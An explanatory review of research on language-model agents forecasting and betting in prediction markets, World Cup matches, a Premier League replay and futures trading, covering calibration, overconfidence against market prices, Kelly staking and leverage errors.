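Four newer models joined Prediction Arena with simulated money on 6 March, three days before the published results end. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% from five trades. These results are almost no evidence of whether newer models are better, because one or two bets can produce them and the simulator filled every order. Zhang and colleagues planned a full run of at least 30 days.

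### All 104 matches of the World Cup

Sport offers a benchmark that Prediction Arena lacked, because a bookmaker's odds imply a probability for every result and can be used to calculate what a simple betting rule would have earned. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four models on every match of the tournament, from 11 June to 19 July 2026. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in its Expert Mode, all used through their consumer apps.

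About 24 hours before each match, the model searched the web and estimated the probabilities of a win for each team and a draw after 90 minutes. It could then bet up to $100 in virtual money on one of these outcomes. After the match, it received the score and assessed its forecast. The limit stayed at $100 regardless of earlier results, so an agent could not run out of money, as it can in KellyBench. The final row of the table shows what a bettor would have made by betting $100 on the bookmaker's favourite in every match.

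| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return on stakes | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Expert Mode | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 32.9% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 68.3% |

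Betting on the favourites made more money than any of the models did, and more than all four combined. Grok had a slightly higher return on the money it staked, but 95% of its bets were on the favourite, so its profit was about what anyone would have made by following the odds.

Following the odds isn't normally profitable. The bookmaker's margin averaged 5%, so someone who bets at accurate odds should expect to lose almost that much. In this tournament, favourites happened to win more often than their odds implied. Those with an implied probability of around 62%, for example, won 78% of their matches. The favourite bettor won 71 of 104 bets, and each winning bet returned about $161 on average, including the stake. Seven fewer wins would have turned the $1,041 profit into a loss, and chance typically moves the number of wins in 104 such matches by about five in either direction. GPT-5.5's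 profit is even more fragile, since it comes from 55 bets averaging $27.

These returns also can't be compared with those from Prediction Arena, because they are percentages of the money staked, not of an account. Claude lost 18.1% of its stakes but only 2.6% of its full allowance, because it bet just $1,519 of the $10,400 it was allowed. An agent that picks bad bets can therefore show only a small loss on its account if it bets little, as may have happened on Polymarket.

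The models forecast about as well as the bookmaker. Ding and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so lower scores are better, and giving each outcome a one-in-three chance would score 0.667. The bookmaker's odds scored 0.4688, Claude 0.4705, Grok 0.4706, GPT-5.5 0.4729 and Gemini 0.4828. No model beat the odds on this measure, but Claude and Grok came within 0.002, and both were narrowly ahead on log loss, another standard measure of accuracy. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches.

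Claude had the best Brier score of the four but lost the most money, partly because most of its bets were against the favourite. A bettor whose forecasts are good overall can still lose money by betting on the few outcomes where the odds are more accurate than the forecast.

The test was also somewhat easier than real betting. Ding and colleagues settled the bets mostly at opening odds, the first prices a bookmaker offers. But the agents searched the web a day before the match, when they could often have found team news or newer odds. A real bettor would have had to accept the bookmaker's current odds.

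### The cost of getting in and out

Fees and spreads can turn a reasonable forecast into a losing trade. Suppose an agent can buy a Kalshi contract at 50 cents and sell it at 48. Zhang and colleagues describe gaps of two to five cents between the buying and selling prices as common. With the standard fee for accepting an existing offer, the agent pays 51.75 cents to buy and receives 46.25 cents if it sells immediately. It loses 10.6% of what it paid, even though the quoted prices have not changed. An agent that waits for the event to be decided avoids the costs of selling, but in Prediction Arena the agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early.

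*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, including fees and the recorded offers to buy and sell. The events were a bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two American football games. The study gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small and by then old model, $1,000 per event and compared it with two simple programs. One bought and sold small amounts at random. The other bought when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and sold when the price rose unusually far above that average. It mostly posted its own offers, which carried a quarter of the fee for accepting someone else's.

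The model lost $110.62, or 2.77%, while the random trader lost $5.13. The model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts, 2,077 compared with 83. It lost 5.3 cents per contract and the random trader lost 6.2, so the larger total doesn't show that the model picked worse trades. The rule-based program gained $66.68, but $64.10 of that came from the bitcoin event, and a single replay of four events is weak evidence for preferring such a rule.

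A larger simulation, *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), covers more capable models. It recorded thousands of Polymarket markets between 6 and 12 February 2026, along with the news and the offers available at that moment. Seven models then decided which contracts to buy, with up to $10 on each. Once the events had been decided, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had gained 17.6% on the money invested and Gemini 3 Flash had gained 6.2%. The other five models lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Of the two profitable models, the one that was right more often here too earned less, as Gemini was right on 75% of its trades and MiMo on 62%.

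Luck could easily account for both profits. A few successful long shots returned more than 1,000% each, which makes the average return very uncertain. Cheng and colleagues divide each model's average return per trade by the standard deviation of its returns and get 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even if all of a model's roughly 5,100 predictions had led to separate, independent trades, those averages would be only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. Luck is a far less likely explanation for the more consistent losses of three other models, which had ratios between −0.17 and −0.22.

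Returns also depended on the size of the stake. An order for a few dollars can usually be filled at the best price, but a larger one uses up the cheapest offers, and the buyer pays more for the rest. When Cheng and colleagues raised the basic stake towards $1,000, Gemini's returns shrank quickly, while MiMo's held up reasonably well until about $500. Their calculation deducts the price of the contracts but not exchange fees.

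### Newer models and better forecasts

Results from the summer of 2026 are more encouraging. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four language model agents repeatedly estimated US economic growth for the first quarter of 2026, and a fixed rule turned their estimates into simulated Polymarket bets. All four ended with a profit, and three did better than the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's running estimate. But all the bets depended on the same published growth figure, so together they amount to little more than a single test.

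Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, offer broader evidence and an explanation of when better forecasts should earn money. Suppose the agent puts the probability of an event at p and the price is q. It buys a number of contracts proportional to p − q, or buys No if the difference is negative. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit on p − q contracts is (p − q)(y − q), and simple algebra gives:

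2 × profit = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the squared error of the price minus the squared error of the agent's forecast. Averaged over many events, it is the agent's advantage in Brier score. The last part is never negative and grows with the gap between the forecast and the price. An agent with a better Brier score than the market will therefore make money under this rule, as long as fees and slippage don't exceed the gain. For example, if the agent forecasts 60%, the price is 40 cents and the event happens, the agent buys 0.2 of a contract and gains 12 cents. Twice that, in dollars, is 0.24, which equals (0.36 − 0.16) + 0.04. An agent slightly less accurate than the market can also make a profit if its forecasts differ enough from the price.

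Gu and colleagues applied the rule to forecasts by many models. Bets based on Claude Fable 5's forecasts returned a profit of 29.0% of the money staked, compared with 26.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two sets of forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 27.9% and 38.9%. All five sets had better Brier scores than the market, and their profits were well outside the margin of error. Most of the 13 other sets, including those from Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, roughly broke even. So the ability to beat these prices seems to be recent and limited to a few models.

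The simulation left out trading costs. Kalshi's standard fee never exceeds 7% of the price paid, so fees alone wouldn't eliminate a return above 25%. Slippage could be a bigger problem because, under the rule, bets are largest where the agent disagrees most with the price. Some of those prices may be out of date or available for only a few contracts.

Simulated and live returns can differ widely. Gemini 3, an older model, returned 14.2% in a simulation that applied the same rule to an earlier set of forecasts, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% trading live in Prediction Arena. The events and dates differed, and in Prediction Arena the model paid real trading costs and decided how much to stake and when to sell. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

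Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, also tried their approach with real money. In April and May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro supplied the forecasts for a $200 account on Kalshi, and ordinary software placed the orders every two hours. The researchers excluded markets on whether someone would say a particular word, because models had forecast these badly in earlier tests, and stopped trading three hours before each event was decided. They call the results very encouraging, but the account ran for only 26 days.

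The agent that Wang and colleagues built had made $53.92 on Polymarket after 20 predictions. That profit is hard to attribute to good forecasting, because the agent's forecasts in the archive behind their replay had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Both accounts were also small enough to get the best available prices most of the time, an advantage that would shrink if the same agents had $10,000 to bet.

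## Are agents overconfident?

Agents seem to trust their own estimates too much when the market price differs. It is less clear whether the probabilities they state are too extreme, and at the 2026 World Cup four models gave probabilities that were not extreme enough. People use "overconfidence" to mean trusting one's own estimates too much, stating probabilities that are too extreme, or giving ranges that are too narrow.

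An agent's probabilities are too extreme if, for example, only 70% of the events it gives a 90% chance happen. Its ranges are too narrow if, for example, it is 80% sure that a share will gain or lose less than 5% in a month, but such ranges contain the actual return only 60% of the time. An agent can also trust its own view too much relative to the market price. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 2 cents, and the agent puts the chance at 10%, its probability is less extreme than the market's. Buying the contract is still overconfident if the market is usually right about such events.

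### Are their probabilities too extreme?

Ding and colleagues compared the probabilities that four models gave their top picks at the World Cup with how often those picks were right. All four models were underconfident, meaning their picks were right more often than they had forecast. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 6.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.7 for Grok, 11.1 for GPT-5.5 and 11.6 for Claude Opus 4.8.

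This is partly because favourites won more often in this tournament than the odds implied, which makes the bookmaker's probabilities look too cautious in hindsight as well. The gaps are also averages over small groups of matches, so chance alone could produce gaps nearly as large. With a few more upsets, the same forecasts might have looked well calibrated or even overconfident.

After each match, the models received the score and graded their own forecasts. When their picks were wrong, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time, Grok 61%, Claude 49% and GPT-5.5 36%. Ding and colleagues call these figures self-reported error rates, but they measure the share of wrong picks that each model labelled incorrect. GPT-5.5 labelled 55% of its wrong picks "partially correct". That may be reasonable, because a model that gave the favourite a 50% chance hasn't clearly made a mistake when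 the favourite loses. The labels would matter more if an agent saved them and used them to decide how far to rely on its later forecasts.

### What did a confidence of 0.72 mean?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a confidence of 0.72 for the bitcoin trade that Nof1 published from Alpha Arena. If this meant a 72% chance that the trade would reach its target, it was a very strong claim.

Bitcoin stood at about $107,983 when Claude decided to buy. The target of $111,000 was $3,017 above that, and the stop at $106,361 was $1,622 below. If Claude had no edge, the trade should break even on average before costs, so the chance p of reaching the target first must satisfy:

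p × 3,017 = (1 − p) × 1,622

This gives a chance of about 35%. The target was almost twice as far away as the stop, so a price with no tendency to rise or fall would usually reach the stop first. The stop was also fairly close compared with Bitcoin's recent price movements. The average four-hour range had been $1,146, and a fall of about one and a half times that would have closed the trade at a loss.

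If the true chance had been 72%, the trade would have been worth more than $1,000 on average, or over 10% of Claude's account. Claude is very unlikely to have found an edge that large in recent prices and standard indicators, which every other trader could also see.

But Nof1 asked only for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and did not define it as the chance of reaching the target. The score could equally have meant the chance that bitcoin would rise at all, or how well the indicators agreed. Claude's other two positions in the same record suggest that it didn't mean the chance of reaching the target, because the scores barely changed while the difficulty of reaching the target changed a lot. Claude gave its XRP trade a confidence of 0.62 and its ether trade 0.68, although the same calculation gives 24% for XRP and 38% for ether.

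The bitcoin trade reached its target, but one success doesn't show whether 0.72 was reasonable, because a trade with only a 35% chance would also succeed about one time in three. A proper test would compare Claude's scores with the results for all 38 trades it made that season. According to Protos, no model in the contest won more than 30% of its trades. If Claude's scores were usually around 0.7 and meant the chance of a profit, they were far too high.

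### Ranges that are too narrow and trends that don't last

The best evidence on forecast ranges comes from *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025), presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. The study used 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each, it gave GPT-4o ten years of the stock's monthly returns and asked for an expected return, plus a low and a high figure that the actual return should fall between 80% of the time.

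GPT-4o's ranges contained the actual return only about 69% of the time. A simple range made by dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the past returns contained it 78% of the time. Those past returns were in GPT-4o's prompt. An agent that can run code could calculate the better range itself, so this weakness may be easy to fix.

Most of the misses were on the upside. The actual return was above GPT-4o's high figure 19% of the time and below its low figure 11% of the time, when each should have happened 10% of the time. The model underestimated how often shares jump, even though its average forecast of 2.0% was above the average actual return of 1.12%. Ranges like these would be most dangerous for an agent that sells short, because it loses money when the price jumps. An agent that buys loses money when the price falls, and the model's estimate of that risk was nearly right.

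GPT-4o also predicted that recent trends would continue when they usually didn't. In 1,283 contests, Chen and colleagues gave it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their returns in the following week. The model put the most weight on the latest returns. Over periods this short, stocks that have just risen tend to fall back, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or warning the model about behavioural biases did not solve the problem. The most effective prompt had GPT-4o reflect on research into the same tendency in human investors and then write itself a new prompt, but this reduced the effect by only about 30%.

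Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar forecasts for the S&P 500, so the habit was not unique to GPT-4o. All three models are old now, but there is some newer evidence of the same kind from trading decisions. Yupeng Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a stock's performance while language models held it with its performance while they stayed out. The models' timing was persistently bad across model families, and shuffling the order of their decisions removed much of the effect. Buying after short-lived rises would produce this pattern, though other habits could too.

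Expecting a trend to continue can be profitable over longer periods and isn't in itself overconfident. The paper-trading account that beat the S&P 500, for example, bought shares that had risen over one to three months. But an agent that wrongly expects a trend to continue and gives too narrow a forecast range will underestimate how much its trade could lose.

### Why don't good forecasts lead to profits?

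AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest with about fifty questions on world events. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

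In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a statistical tie between professional forecasters and the best bots. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The very best people may still be ahead, since professionals took the top four individual places. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

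These results mostly come from different systems than the trading losses do, which may be why the two seem to conflict. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top forecasters are usually specialised systems built by start-ups, and puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. Most of the trading contests used general models already available in late 2025 or early 2026, before the forecasting bots had caught up with the professionals.

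Making money from forecasts is also harder than doing well in a forecasting tournament, because an AI usually has to improve on the market price rather than just be more accurate than the other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. It announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with these people. On the benchmark's market questions, however, forecasters see a recent price before they answer, and most would score better by repeating it.

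*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. This comparison put the entries at a disadvantage, because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. But about 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt.

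The benchmark's organisers also ran baseline models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9. The models clearly used the price, but their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average, which is fairly direct evidence that they trusted their own views too much. The fault isn't universal, since the best AI entry, Cassi, scored about six points more than repeating the price would have.

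### The largest disagreements are often mistakes

An agent trades only when its forecast disagrees with the price. A large disagreement can mean that the agent has noticed something the market missed or that it has made a mistake. An agent that trades on its largest disagreements therefore also tends to trade on its largest errors.

Suppose the agent's estimates miss the true probability with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the market's with a standard deviation of 3. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. The agent estimates 60% and the price is 50 cents, so it sees an edge of ten points. With no other information, the best estimate combines the two and gives more weight to the more accurate one:

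weight on the agent = 3² ÷ (8² + 3²) = 9 ÷ 73 ≈ 0.12

The best estimate is therefore about 51.2%, so the ten-point edge is worth only 1.2 points on average. If the buying and selling prices are two points apart, an agent that buys now and sells later can expect to lose money. Holding until the event is decided saves half of that gap, but Kalshi's standard fee at this price adds 1.75 cents.

This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated agent. Its errors average zero over all its forecasts, but when its estimate is ten points above the price, on average 8.8 of those points come from its own error and 1.2 from the market's.

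A more accurate agent can give its own estimate more weight. If its errors were as small as the market's, the ten-point disagreement would imply an edge of five points. But an agent and the market may make some of the same mistakes because they rely on the same news. If the errors were the same size as in the original example but had a correlation of 0.3, the edge would be only about 0.3 points. The agent can avoid overestimating its edge by moving its estimate towards the price before it calculates the edge. In the original example, it would then calculate an edge of 1.2 points and not trade the contract.

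Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models to test how profitable it is to bet on a model's disagreements with the market. Stakes proportional to the disagreement returned more than 25% for the best models. When they instead bet only on the largest disagreement in each group of related markets, Claude Fable 5's forecasts lost about 19% and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 13%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's better set of forecasts still made a profit, but its return fell by 30 percentage points, to about 9%.

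Staking less on larger disagreements did not work well either, and roughly broke even or lost a little for all three models. So the large disagreements contained useful information, but betting everything on the very largest was risky.

Among older models, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 won a much smaller share of their bets as their disagreement with the market grew, while the win rates of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus stayed roughly flat. A lower win rate does not prove worse judgement, because large disagreements often involve cheap contracts, which can lose most of the time and still make money. But the returns are also consistent with worse judgement by GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. They lost 4.4% and 9.1% respectively, even under a rule that limited stakes on large disagreements. Claude Opus gained 17.5% with stakes proportional to the disagreement.

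The World Cup results also suggest that the models were wrong to back their own views. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmaker's, so any edge had to come from small differences. Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that all four models lost money betting against the market, but their detailed results show losses for only three. On bets against the bookmaker's favourite, Claude lost 24% of its stakes, GPT-5.5 lost 14% and Gemini lost 12%, while Grok gained 33% on five bets.

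Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but still placed 58% of its bets against the favourite, which looks like overconfidence. But favourites did so well in this tournament that almost anyone who kept betting against them would have lost money. We can't tell from Claude's 42 or so bets against favourites how the same approach would do in a more typical tournament.

### Accuracy and profit can come apart

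Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, in which a forecaster is more accurate than the market but would lose money by betting on the outcome where the two disagree most.

| Outcome | True chance | Price | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 cents | 61% |
| B | 10% | 89 cents | 39% |
| C | 85% | 1 cent | 0% |

The forecast is very inaccurate, but the market prices are even worse. The squared differences from the true chances add up to 1.12 for the forecast and 1.33 for the prices, mainly because the price of B is so far off. However, the forecaster disagrees most with the market about A, and buying A means paying 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average. The forecaster would have done much better to bet against B.

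An agent can also make money when its forecasts are less accurate than the market's prices. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, the price is 50 cents and the agent's estimate is 90%. The agent is badly overconfident and much further from the truth than the market, but it still makes an average of 10 cents on each contract it buys because the price was too low. GPT-5.5 may be a real example. With one of the prompts that Gu and colleagues tested, its forecasts were less accurate than the prices, but trading on them returned 16.8%.

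An agent can also lose money because its training rewarded the wrong kind of accuracy. *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025), a workshop paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes a small Qwen model trained to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly flat the next day. Training made the model's predictions much more accurate, but the trained model earned less in simulated trading than the untrained version.

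The reward was the same for every correct answer, but a trader's profit depends on the size of each price movement. A model that correctly predicts three rises of 1% and then misses a fall of 5% is right 75% of the time but loses about 2%. Jang and colleagues blame this mismatch and the lack of any measure of risk in the reward, not overconfidence. A loss after good forecasts therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent was overconfident.

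### Agents that declined to bet

Several agents passed up bets, which an agent that always trusted its own view would rarely do, since its estimate would almost always differ at least slightly from the price. At the World Cup, GPT-5.5 declined to bet on 49 of the 104 matches and Claude on 31, and both staked far less than the $100 limit when they did bet. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades on Polymarket.

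This is evidence that the models weren't generally eager to bet, but it doesn't show that they could tell good bets from bad ones. Claude was selective about which matches it bet on and still lost money, while Gemini and Grok bet on nearly every match and made a profit.

Ordinary software can make an agent more selective. Gu and colleagues used a rule that places no order when the forecast falls between the buying and selling prices. In their live test on Kalshi, Gemini 3 Pro made 1,605 forecasts. The software placed 396 orders based on them, of which 236 were filled. The $200 account grew by 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a large part of the profit came from a few trades.

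## Do agents stake sensible amounts?

Agents often stake much more than their forecasts justify. Many know the standard formula for sizing a bet, and some wrote correct code for it but never ran it. On one trading platform, the typical agent used five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets. With smaller stakes, most of these agents would have lost much less, though they still wouldn't have made a profit because their forecasts gave them no edge.

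### The Kelly criterion

Someone who finds a good bet still has to decide how much of their bankroll, the total money they have for betting, to stake. The stake should be large enough to make the bet worthwhile but small enough that one loss doesn't wipe out the bankroll. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

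Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds for every pound staked. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of the bankroll multiplies it by 1 + rf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Because these factors multiply from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

g(f) = p × ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the slope of this function is zero, which means that pr ÷ (1 + rf) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

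f = [rp − (1 − p)] ÷ r

The part in brackets is the expected profit per pound staked. If it is zero or negative, the bettor should stake nothing. At even odds, r is 1 and the formula becomes 2p − 1, so an agent that believes it has a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of its bankroll.

Now suppose the true chance is only 52%. In 100 bets, the agent will typically win 52 and lose 48, which multiplies its bankroll by 1.2⁵² × 0.8⁴⁸, or about 0.29. It loses about 71% of its money despite having an edge on every bet. The Kelly stake for a 52% chance is 4%, and with an edge this small, staking more than about twice the Kelly amount will typically shrink the bankroll over many bets.

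Most runs lose money, even though each bet gains 0.8% of the bankroll on average. Over 100 bets, that gain compounds to an average bankroll of about 2.2 times the starting amount, but a few extremely lucky runs produce that average.

The usual protection is fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount, such as a half or a quarter. The table shows the typical bankroll, as a multiple of the starting amount, after 100 even-odds bets by an agent that believes it has a 60% chance of winning each one.

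| Stake | If the true chance is 60% | If the true chance is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly (20%) | 7.49 | 0.29 |
| Half Kelly (10%) | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| Quarter Kelly (5%) | 2.40 | 1.08 |

Betting a quarter of the Kelly stake grows the bankroll much more slowly than betting the full stake when the agent has estimated its edge correctly. But it still makes a small profit when the real edge is only a fifth of the estimate, and agents that bet where they disagree with the market tend to overestimate their edge.

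Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, a professional gambler who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, staked only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly formula. Benter also blended the model's probabilities with those implied by the public odds, which reduces the estimated edge used to calculate the stake.

### A season of Premier League betting

KellyBench, named after the criterion, replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season. An agent's score for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, so an agent with accurate probabilities does best by staking the Kelly amount. Agents can bet on a match's result (home win, draw or away win) or on whether it will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. They start with £220, which Grady and colleagues scale up to £100,000 when reporting results.

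Five models played the season five times each.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that went broke | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

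Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude could easily be due to chance. All the runs used the same season's results, so a different season might have changed the models' ranking. The models date from early 2026. Grady and colleagues left two others, Grok 4.20 and Arcee Trinity, out of the main results because they mostly failed to complete the season in an earlier test.

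The task was harder because the bookmaker's margin was about 5.3% and agents had to place at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays. Grady and colleagues set the betting minimum so that agents couldn't avoid the work by sitting out the season.

But having to bet didn't force agents to lose much, because they could bet a penny each time. If all 120 penny bets lost, an agent would lose £1.20 of its original £220, or about 0.5%. An agent that bet this way all season would have beaten the average return of every model. One GPT-5.4 run came close to this strategy. It used about 160 tool calls to build a prediction model, found that the bookmaker's odds were slightly more accurate, and then bet a penny on 60% of matchdays.

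A person with two years' experience of modelling football and a week to prepare gained 5.1% from 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, the bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. The small number of bets does suggest that a careful bettor would have found few worth making at these odds.

### Were the forecasts or the stakes to blame?

The last column of the table shows that every model's forecasts were worse than the market's, by log loss, on the bets it placed. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 and one of 80% scores 0.22, so lower is better.

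Log loss is directly connected to the Kelly criterion. Suppose a bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible results of a match in proportion to its own probabilities, and the bookmaker takes no margin. The bankroll is then multiplied by p ÷ q, where p is the probability the bettor gave the actual result and q is the probability implied by the market's odds. Average logarithmic growth per match therefore equals the market's log loss minus the bettor's. With a disadvantage of 0.016, as GPT-5.4 and Claude had, the bettor would have about 20% of its money left after 100 matches. With Kimi's disadvantage of 0.080, it would have almost nothing left.

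No staking rule can make forecasts like these profitable on average, and because the bookmaker also took a margin, the right stake was close to zero. But the agents' losses still depended on how much they staked. Over 200 bets at these odds, a bettor with no edge loses on average about 10% of the bankroll by staking 1% of it each time, and about 40% by staking 5%. Grady and colleagues also identify poor forecasts as the main cause of the losses, and say poor risk management often made them worse.

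One run by Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a sound staking formula can turn a bad forecast into a bad bet. On the first matchday, Burnley, who had just won promotion, played Manchester City, the reigning champions. Claude's prediction code gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8 implied 12.5%.

Claude used quarter Kelly. The full Kelly stake is (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) ÷ 7, or 31.5% of the bankroll, and a quarter of that is about £17. Claude bet £17 on Burnley and a total of £11 on a draw and a low-scoring match, and lost all £28. The arithmetic was correct, but the forecast was absurdly high, and dividing the stake by four didn't compensate nearly enough. If Claude had given its own estimate a weight of 12% and the bookmaker's 88%, it would have staked only about £2 on Burnley.

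Claude then worked out what had gone wrong and rebuilt its prediction model to include the bookmaker's odds, much as Benter had done. Its bankroll fell to £135 but recovered to £219, so the run almost broke even. Most agents handled promoted teams worse. Luton Town, also newly promoted, had no Premier League matches in the historical data, and in 22 of the 25 runs the agent had no general method for such teams. In one run, GLM-5 noticed the problem and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

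Runs that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never changed lost 70.0%. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.4 and Claude, which adapted most, also had the best forecasts. Still, one Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, which is sensible if the losses are evidence that it had overestimated its edge.

### Kelly code that never ran

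Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent placed its bets without using Kelly or any other principled rule. In seven, it wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it.

Kimi K2.5 had the worst accident. In one run, it wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function but couldn't format its software commands correctly. After about 50 broken commands in a row, one malformed command placed a bet of about £114,000 (on the scaled-up figures) on Burnley against Luton. The bet was 98% of Kimi's bankroll, which had grown 16% over the season to about £116,000, and the run ended in ruin.

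Other runs had different staking faults. One Gemini run placed 13 bets at once on the second matchday, with 38% of its bankroll at risk, and never recovered. Another loosened its rules to accept bets with an expected loss of up to 10%, and went broke. In one Kimi run, the agent calculated a Kelly stake for its final bet but staked everything instead.

In Gemini's only profitable run, a coding mistake meant that every stake was calculated from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the account's current balance, so its bets didn't grow as it won. This would have cost it money if it had a lasting edge, but may have protected some of its winnings if it didn't.

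GPT-5.4 also discussed Kelly at length and then used a simpler rule, typically staking 4% to 8% of the bankroll on each bet. This may be reasonable, because a fixed percentage doesn't depend on the estimated edge, so a wildly wrong forecast can't produce an enormous stake. But it treats favourites and long shots alike. At even odds, 8% is the full Kelly stake if the true chance of winning is 54%. At odds of 10, which imply a 10% chance, it is the full Kelly stake if the true chance is about 17%.

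GPT-5.4's best run shows how risky it can be to stake 8% of the bankroll on a single bet. The bankroll rose from £220 to £496, but the agent then lost ten bets in a row in the spring. Its next win was an £8.64 bet at odds of 10 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, which returned £86.40. If £8.64 was 8% of the bankroll, the agent had £108 left before that bet, 78% less than at the peak. The run finished 34.1% ahead, but it would have made a loss if that bet had failed.

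### Five times leverage in every market

DXRG's fleet of agents trading perpetual futures shows a different staking error on a larger scale. The agents traded with simulated money, and most ran Qwen 3.7 Plus. Barton and colleagues analysed the 6,400 positions that the agents closed between 8 June and 24 July 2026. They sorted the positions into six equal groups by volatility, measured as how much the price had been moving from hour to hour over the previous day.

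| | Calmest group | Most volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move (standard deviation) | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median position size | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in all six groups. If leverage of 5 was right for the calmest group, keeping the same risk in the most volatile group would have required leverage of about 0.9 (5 ÷ 5.7), which involves no borrowing.

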